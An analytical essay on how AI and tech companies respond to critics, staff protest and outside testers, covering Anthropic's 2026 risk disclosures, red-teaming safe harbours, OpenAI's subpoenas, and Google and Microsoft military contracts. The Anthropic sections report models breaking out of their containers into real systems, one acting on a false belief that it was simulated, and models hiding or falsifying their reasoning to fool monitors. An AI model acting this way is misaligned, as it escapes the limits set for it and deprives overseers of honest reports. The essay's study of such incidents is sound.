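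But every company can use the same argument, and they cannot all be the most careful one. Coxon told Axios that at times there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. The choice is also less stark than the table suggests, because a company can slow down for a month. Both companies did so in the summer of 2026 without any agreement. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models broke into outside systems, Nolan (2026) reported. The dilemma may still rule out a two-year pause, but it is a weak reason to refuse a short one.

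### What Anthropic disclosed

In a 186-page risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also described "Model 2", a system that its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model like this protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that misbehaves inside the company.

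Some of the report was embarrassing. Since May 2025 Anthropic had used filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It did not run them on its contractors' 133 million conversations until April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse is a case of decoupling, since the company had formally adopted a safeguard but did not apply it in part of its daily work. Outsiders could read about the lapse because Anthropic had published it. The report also described agents that had access to sensitive resources and worked without monitoring or restrictions, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

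Outside reviewers can check a company's risk reports. METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating research. In May METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. Such a review is better evidence than the company's report alone, because the company does not write the review's conclusions.

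Even if Anthropic was right in August to call the risk from misalignment low, it may not stay low. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, it will rise as Anthropic makes them more capable, unless its safeguards improve as quickly.

### What Anthropic left unanswered

Anthropic was less forthcoming with Congress. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar sent the company questions about three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions or released the logs he had asked for.

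He listed several gaps in what Anthropic had disclosed. The company had not said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment meant to hold it. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs but had not said which models or dates they covered. It also had not said whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had safeguards that could prevent a repeat.

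The facts Anthropic did disclose also troubled Casar. The first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced a similar failure, and Casar saw no sign that Anthropic would have found the incidents by itself. In one of them, the model Mythos 5 correctly inferred that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

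A company may have good reasons to withhold raw logs, which could help attackers or expose a third party's systems. Those reasons apply much less to a count of how often models had escaped. Competition is also a weak explanation for omitting the count, because publishing it would not slow training.

On 31 August, Anthropic promised to work with METR on an independent review. In a later assessment of the incidents, it admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment "of this severity". City AM, citing the *Financial Times*, also reported that September that the UK's AI Security Institute had not been given Claude Mythos 5.1 to test before its release. The British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

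### Staff doubts in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

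The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful models for internal use only. Several employees said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. That is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that the most senior people worried most, though he may have been thinking of senior researchers.

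Two dozen anonymous sources can show that a debate exists, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees share the doubts. But neither company told Mills that the fears were unfounded. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson gave the example of a recent model whose pretraining Anthropic had delayed to allow for more security.

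That delay is closer to substantive change than anything in the July letter, since it altered a model's schedule. How much the company sacrificed is unclear. Spending a few weeks on security while a new data centre was running late anyway would be almost no sacrifice.

### Candour, absorption or alarmism?

The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic is being honest about a danger it cannot remove alone. The risk report, the summer's pause in training, and the staff who contradict the company's more reassuring statements under their own names all support this. The unanswered questions from Congress and the abandoned pledge fit it less well, though a company that thinks it cannot stop alone might honestly withdraw a promise to do so.

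A less charitable explanation is that agreeing with critics weakens their criticism. A reporter can't expose a danger that the chief executive has already described, and a worried employee may stay if the boss sounds worried too. Coxon seems to have had something similar in mind when he asked researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". This can happen even if everyone at Anthropic, including Hubinger, is sincere, and the company can still release its next model on schedule.

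Others think the warnings serve the company. In 2025 David Sacks called them part of a "regulatory capture strategy", 404 Media reported, meaning an attempt to get rules that suit Anthropic, for instance by burdening smaller competitors. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported a Californian safety law that exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. Fear can also sell a product by making it sound powerful. But fear has cost Anthropic money too, because US export controls forced it to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026. The suspension doesn't disprove the accusation, since a company can misjudge its own publicity. Anthropic also had a more routine reason to mention catastrophe that year, because a company selling shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks.

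Comparing what executives say in private and in public would help to test the charge of alarmism. A company exaggerating for profit would sound more frightened in its press releases than in its internal messages. But Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers expressed fear privately while choosing sensible-sounding words for the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He is only one witness, but internal messages released in a lawsuit could confirm or contradict his account.

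Telling candour from absorption would require records of decisions. For each model, Anthropic could publish the planned and actual start dates for training and the reason for any difference. It could also report how often its safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one. Their agreement with Coxon would mean something in practice if they often won delays that customers and investors disliked, but the frankness of their writing would matter much less if they never did.

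Anthropic's support for pacing AI development will be easier to judge once there is an agreement to sign. A freeze benefits whichever company is ahead, so signing one while in the lead would prove little. It would be more convincing if Anthropic accepted inspection of its training runs, including those for models it never meant to release, while a competitor had the better model.

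## How do companies treat critics outside the firm?

A company can make work harder for university researchers and campaigners, even though it cannot fire them. It can cut off their access to the data or product they want to study, or demand their documents through a lawsuit. It can also fund academics who might otherwise criticise it, and its owners and executives can fund election campaigns against politicians who want to regulate it.

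### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory studied which political ads Facebook showed to which people. They asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. These explanations gave clues to how advertisers had chosen their audiences.

On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the personal accounts of researchers on an NYU project. It also cut off their access to its APIs, which other software uses to obtain Facebook's data, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). Two of the researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, had been using such data to study how misinformation spreads.

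Facebook defended the decision on privacy grounds. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Mike Clark (2021) wrote for the company that the extension collected information about users who had never installed it, and that its makers had built it to evade Facebook's detection systems. Facebook had warned the makers in summer 2020, before the launch, and that October gave them 45 days to stop. It later offered them its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 elections, but they declined. Clark also said the shutdown was in line with a privacy programme that Facebook ran under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order.

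Edelson and McCoy replied that they collected identifying information only about advertisers, and that Facebook was "using privacy as a pretext", according to NYU Tandon's *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts*. Both descriptions of the data could be true, because an advertiser is also a Facebook user who never installed the extension. In that case, Facebook was protecting the privacy of people who had paid to show their messages to the public. Common Dreams (2021) reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had recommended the extension, said Facebook's privacy claims "simply do not hold water". Two days after the shutdown, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau told Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

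Facebook had reason to worry about outsiders copying its data, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who collected users' details through an app. But its alternative, giving researchers records that it selected, was a poor substitute because they couldn't use those records to check whether it had left anything out.

### Testing an AI model can break the rules

The American Civil Liberties Union could test Amazon's facial recognition because Amazon sold it to the public, and Amazon disputed the method only afterwards. Testing a chatbot usually requires an account too, and the terms of service may forbid the test. To find out whether a model will explain how to build a weapon, a tester has to ask it, which a company's usage policy forbids. The company can then close the account or, in principle, sue. It has a good reason for the rule, because a criminal would ask the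 same question.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers doing research in the public interest had their accounts suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. The paper omits most of the details to protect the testers' anonymity, but one case was already public. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 co-authors, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Midjourney also warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You." That clause might cover a tester who generates a copyrighted character to prove that the system can do it.

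US law adds to the worry because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and a copyright law lets them sue people who get around technical protections. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. The newspaper was an opponent in court, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a safety researcher, but a cautious university lawyer might not rely on that difference.

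Longpre and colleagues write that such fears lead researchers to choose milder tests and to share their findings only with personal contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did test models, so it leaves out anyone who decided against testing and may understate how many people the rules deter.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to make two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbour: a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Testers would have to avoid other people's private data, promptly report what they find, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second is a technical safe harbour: the company would try not to suspend these testers' accounts and would give them a transparent way to appeal. Testers need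 both promises because a company that has agreed not to sue them could still suspend their accounts.

Companies can find it hard to tell a tester from a criminal who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would spread the work of checking applicants, though a company could still choose only friendly partners. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could examine suspensions afterwards. In both cases, protection would depend on what the tester did, so a person who used a flaw to hurt someone would not qualify. Neither promise would protect a tester from criminal charges, which are a risk when a test might produce illegal images.

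Several companies already had safe harbours for people who looked for ordinary security faults, such as a way into another user's account. These seldom covered people who tested whether a model would produce hate speech or dangerous advice. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so testers depended on the goodwill of the company they were testing.

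OpenAI is the clearest case of a company acting on the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Companies can adopt it instead of writing their own, but it protects only people who test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

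### Paying people to find bias

Some companies have invited outsiders to look for faults. On 30 July 2021, four days before Facebook shut out the New York researchers, Twitter opened what it called the industry's first bounty competition for algorithmic bias. Security teams had long paid "bug bounties" to people who reported flaws in software. Twitter applied the idea to the algorithm that had cropped users' photographs, and gave contestants the code, according to Tech Brew (2021). The winning entry showed that the algorithm favoured faces more after a computer had edited them to look younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned.

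Twitter took little risk in running the contest, because it had already admitted the bias and cut back on automatic cropping, as it recounts in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but pointed out that the algorithm was relatively unimportant and the prizes for the five winners totaled only $7,000. AlgorithmWatch thought opening the algorithm that chose what users saw in their timelines would have been a much bigger step. Even so, the contestants found harms that the company's own tests had missed, and Twitter didn't control what they looked for. Anyone could enter, whereas OpenAI chose METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

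### OpenAI's subpoenas

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can use a subpoena to demand documents from people who are not part of the case. The recipient has to hand them over or object, and usually needs a lawyer to do either. A company involved in a lawsuit can therefore impose legal costs on a critic it hasn't sued, even if it never receives a document.

One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees where Calvin was general counsel. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure and was campaigning for SB 53, a Californian bill to make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, who accused the company of betraying its founding mission as a non-profit.

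Calvin waited until the bill had become law to accuse OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). He said Musk had never funded Encode. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, received similar demands. He said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. At least seven non-profit critics of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

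OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was paying for its opponents' campaigns. Kwon said that subpoenas were a routine way to find out, that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, and that the process server had called Calvin to arrange a time. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, said the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

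Kwon published the nine requests in Encode's subpoena, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Several fit his explanation, including those for any donations from Musk and contact with him about the lawsuit. But the seventh covers all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentions Musk only as one example. Another covers everything about OpenAI's governance, whether or not Musk was involved. Kwon replied that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. They do, but a group with three employees has to pay for its side of the negotiation, and Encode was trying to get a bill passed at the time.

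Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, while Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other civilly. OpenAI could have asked the court to enforce the requests if it badly needed the documents. But litigants often drop requests that turn out not to be worth a hearing, so not going to court doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone.

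The court also limited OpenAI's search. One of the nine requests concerned Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI. That August, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI must wait to demand more evidence about the offer and any part Meta had played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him without becoming "a frightening power". A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, the question that had interested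 Encode.

### Technology money and tobacco money

O'Leary's question about who funds a critic also applies to academics who take money from technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares this money with the tobacco industry's funding of research. In 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health experts. They then set up a council to fund research. By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million, and the research it funded had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

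Much of the research that tobacco companies funded was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive and preferred studies that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. The companies could then show juries a list of the medical schools they had supported. A funder can influence a field this way without asking any scientist to lie, because researchers who need grants learn which questions get funded.

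Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science research professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They counted anyone who had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 technology companies. Many professors did not publish enough information to tell, so the last column of the table gives two shares, one assuming none of them had taken company money and one assuming all of them had.

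| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

If past jobs and support during graduate training also count, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories had some financial link to these companies. This measure is broad enough to include a professor who did one internship as a student. The companies had funded the same share of AI professors in general as of those who wrote about ethics, so there is no sign that they singled out their potential critics. All four universities are elite, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying their results to other universities.

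The comparison with tobacco helps show how money can shape a field by influencing which questions researchers study. Its main weakness is the lack of evidence about intent. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their plans, but no such collection exists for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse them of a deliberate plan. AI also has many uses that benefit people, while cigarettes have very few. And AI researchers, unlike scientists who study smokers, often depend on the industry for access, so refusing all contact could make their research worse.

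The study shows a widespread conflict of interest, but it cannot show how far the money changed anyone's conclusions because it does not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

Google has said that policy influence does not drive its work with universities. A former employee of its policy department disputed this and described using a professor to influence policy. Google has also treated funding as a source of bias in a critic's work, questioning research by the Campaign for Accountability, a group critical of Google, because Oracle, a competitor, had paid for it.

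### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC, supports candidates who favour light regulation and opposes some who want stricter rules. It and its affiliated committees raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $12.5 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another main donor, though an executive's gift is not a company decision.

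The totals depend on what is counted. The committee gave NOTUS (2026) a figure of $125 million for the second half of 2025, including affiliated non-profit groups. The campaign finance tracker Citation Needed lists Leading the Future and two affiliates as having raised $80.8 million over the whole election cycle and spent $37.6 million. In *Beneficiaries*, it also counts more than $207 million in federal contributions from AI industry sources. That sum is a poor measure of opposition to AI regulation because it includes $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for a cryptocurrency committee.

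Supporters of regulation have super PACs too. By late June they had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million from groups that wanted more freedom for the industry, according to Fortune (2026), which placed Anthropic on the pro-regulation side and OpenAI on the other. The two sides spent money on the same race only once, in the primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future had made one candidate there, state legislator Alex Bores, its first target because he had sponsored an AI safety bill. Leading the Future also had far more money left in July, with about $31 million, than the new Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for strong safety rules and had less than $400,000, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

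There is a good case that this is ordinary lobbying. It is legal, both sides do it, and other industries also support the opponents of politicians whose laws would cost them money. Candidates ask voters for power over the industry, which Calvin and the New York researchers did not do. A candidate can also keep criticising AI companies after losing an election, while a researcher who loses access to a model may have nothing left to study.

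The money may still deter other politicians. A legislator who has watched a committee spend millions against a colleague might decide to work on another subject, which would be hard to detect because there is no record of bills that nobody introduces. The results by June suggested that any such effect was limited. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" in that month's primaries. Fortune concluded that AI companies had gained very little from their spending across 35 elections.

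The comparison with ordinary lobbying also does not excuse secrecy. Leading the Future has to report its donors, but its non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to. Build American AI campaigns against stricter regulation and presents its cause as having broad public support, yet people who see its advertisements cannot find out who paid for them, which is the same complaint OpenAI made about Encode.

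## When do companies change a decision after protest, and does the change last?

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after thousands of its employees objected. In April 2026 hundreds of employees objected to a broader Pentagon contract, but Google signed it the next day. In 2025 Microsoft dismissed employees who had protested against its work for the Israeli military, but four weeks later it withdrew some of the services they had complained about.

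### How organisations come to abandon an algorithm

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to make a company or public body stop developing or using an algorithm. By the time of the study, organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16.

The researchers began with cases they knew from earlier work, then searched three databases of AI incidents, asked campaigners and academics, and looked for more cases outside the United States and Europe. They picked cases with enough public documents for a timeline, covered many fields, and stopped when new cases revealed no new themes. The 24 out of 40 is therefore not a success rate. The method also favours campaigns that got into the news, because a company that quietly shelves a tool leaves few documents.

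They sorted the events into six phases:

- **Discovery:** people learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard about it.
- **Diagnosis:** critics collect evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and home care nurses estimated how a planned algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
- **Dissemination:** critics publicise the problem through protests, social media or the press.
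- **Dialogue:** the owner answers them, or fails to.
- **Decision:** the owner repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or abandons it, or the law forces the owner to stop.
- **Death:** the owner winds the system down, and people it harmed may seek compensation.

Campaigns skipped some of these phases and returned to others. Many owners tried to repair their algorithm before further criticism led them to give it up. Some phases have a fixed order by definition, since nobody can publicise a harm before discovering it.

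Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so voluntarily, often after press coverage or a large audit. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department halted a four-year-old pilot that predicted child maltreatment. Courts could stop owners who refused to cooperate, but this took years. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

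Owners dropped consumer products faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than algorithms that a whole benefits office depended on. Criticism was less likely to lead to a change when owners settled it in private.

Few owners explained their decisions, and Johnson and colleagues had only public sources. They suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts influenced some decisions without any public record of it. A news story two weeks before a withdrawal is good evidence that publicity affected the timing, but the owner may already have had doubts about the product.

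A company can also stay in business after customers abandon its product. When Palo Alto dropped PredPol, a predictive policing company, PredPol still had contracts with dozens of other cities. It changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product.

### Project Maven

In April 2018, Google employees petitioned chief executive Pichai to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract involving drone footage, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Digital Trends reported that more than 4,000 people signed the petition. At the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract (Inquirer, *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*).

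A week later Google published its AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google also promised more work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

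Google's principles might not have forbidden Maven itself, because software that picks out vehicles in drone video is not obviously a weapon, and governments have agreed on few norms for surveillance. Even so, the change was substantive, because Google gave up the contract its employees had objected to and publicly limited what it would build next.

The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) calls the system Palantir's Maven and says the US used it in the war against Iran. The petition changed what Google did but did not stop the military from getting the technology. Google's change may still have been enough for an employee who did not want to help choose targets.

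### The walkout organisers

In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. One of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker, had also campaigned against Maven. Within about a week, Google stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration, which had been one of the organisers' demands.

In April 2019 *WIRED* reported on a letter in which Whittaker and another organiser, Claire Stapleton, told colleagues that Google was retaliating against them. Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote that two months after the walkout the company told her it was demoting her and taking away half her staff. She said it reversed the demotion after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker wrote that Google had told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics and at the AI Now Institute, which she had co-founded.

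Google denied retaliating against either of them. It said it investigated every such complaint and often gave employees new assignments as the business changed. Both women left that summer.

Google often reorganises, as its ethics teams found, so a change of role soon after a protest is weak evidence of retaliation. The reversed demotion is stronger evidence, because a company with a sound business reason for a demotion would be less likely to reverse it once a lawyer got involved. But the demotion could also have been one manager's mistake, which Google corrected. Making Martin's comparison with similar managers who had not organised anything would help show which explanation is right.

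### The end of Google's weapons pledge

Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. They had lasted less than seven years. NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) compared the two versions. The old version listed what Google would not design or deploy, while the new one promises due diligence to align its work with "user goals, social responsibility" and principles of international law. An employee could argue that a particular contract broke the old promise, but the new one is much harder to break.

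Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the revision by arguing that democracies should lead AI development amid growing global competition. That is a serious argument for helping democratic governments defend themselves, but a weaker one for dropping a ban on surveillance that violates accepted norms, since democracies are supposed to respect those norms anyway.

Under the new principles, Google still left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. But in April it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had signed a letter against the deal the day before.

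Under the contract, AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Experts told Nolan that the limits were unenforceable (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Google said that providing access to its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

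Some employees had tried to stop the deal from inside. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch and writing a framework that nobody evaluated. He also reports that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined to help route electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

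### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In February 2025 Microsoft ejected five employees from a meeting with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, for protesting against its contracts with the Israeli military, according to *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI* (Biesecker, 2025). Protests continued through the spring.

On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or on clouds that other companies ran for the Israeli government. The finding therefore did not rule out that its technology had caused harm, though many readers would have thought it did.

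On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling.

Meanwhile, current and former employees and local activists set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters, and on 26 August seven people occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four employees that week, two of whom had joined the sit-in, according to The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025). FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest* reported that the company cited serious policy breaches.

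On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper but not the protesters. He wrote that the newspaper's sources had "information we could not access" because Microsoft does not read its customers' data.

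The dismissals and the withdrawal are compatible. Most employers would dismiss someone who occupied the president's office, whatever the cause, so the sit-in is a poor test of whether Microsoft punished people for their views. It is harder to explain why the first review found nothing. The second review relied on Microsoft's own business records, including figures for the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft probably already had some of that evidence in May, although the newspaper had since told the investigators where to look.

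Microsoft finished the review in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it confirmed the September findings, promised stricter checks before national security contracts, and described a portal where employees can report concerns anonymously. *The Guardian* reported the new controls in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). These steps are managed acceptance, because Microsoft will still decide what to do about each concern. Cutting off the services was a substantive change to one part of the relationship, but Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud and AI services. A year after the camp, the organisers still wanted Microsoft to cut all ties, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

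As with Maven, the customer could turn to other suppliers. Sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon. By May 2026 Israeli defence units had shifted much of their computing to Amazon and Google, according to *The Decoder*.

### What made the companies change?

The table compares Google's two decisions and Microsoft's.

| | Google and Maven, 2018 | Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Microsoft and Israel, 2025 |
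|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff protest** | Over 4,000 signatures, dozens of resignations | About 600 signatures at first, later about 1,000 | Disrupted meetings, a camp and a sit-in |
| **Press** | Months of coverage | Less attention than OpenAI's similar deal | An investigation that revealed new facts |
| **Competitors** | No common position | Most had accepted similar terms | Amazon and Google could take over the work |
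| **Cost of giving way** | One contract and some future military work | Pentagon business and possible penalties | Some services to one unit |
| **Outcome** | Google did not renew | Google signed | Microsoft withdrew those services |

The explanation that best fits all three outcomes is how much giving way would cost the company. Press reports in 2018 put Maven's initial value to Google at about $9 million, though leaked emails showed that executives hoped for far more later. Microsoft kept most of its business with the Israeli ministry. In 2026, by contrast, Google had just seen the Pentagon order the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products because Anthropic had refused similar terms. But Anthropic did refuse, so a high cost does not by itself determine what a company does. Outsiders may also assume that a concession cost little just because a company made it.

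Press exposure mattered most at Microsoft. Six months of protest had led to a finding of no evidence, but the company withdrew the services within eight weeks of one newspaper investigation. Press and staff pressure are hard to separate, though, because the investigation reportedly drew on leaked Microsoft documents. Someone with access to those documents may have achieved more than the protesters in Smith's office. Investors argued in a filing on Microsoft's website that the company had acted "only after persistent media reporting and employee and public outcry".

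Customers had some influence over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Users boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. A lawyer who compared OpenAI's contract with Google's told Nolan that OpenAI's seemed to include a guarantee against some domestic surveillance that Google's lacked. This fits Johnson and colleagues' finding about consumer products, since far more people can easily cancel a chatbot subscription than a military cloud contract.

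Regulation may have affected Microsoft too. The data was in the European Union, where privacy law is strict, and the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the company was investigating whether its Israeli subsidiary had exposed it to legal risks there. A shareholder proposal from the Catholic justice group IPJC (2026) also lists a European data protection issue among the company's risks. Microsoft cited only its principles and terms of service when explaining its decision.

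Competitors can push a company toward or away from restricting how its technology is used. Three companies restricted police use of facial recognition in the same month of 2020, but in 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms like Google's. A manager at Google could then argue that if Google refused, another company would do the work. That was also true in 2018, but it didn't determine Google's decision that year.

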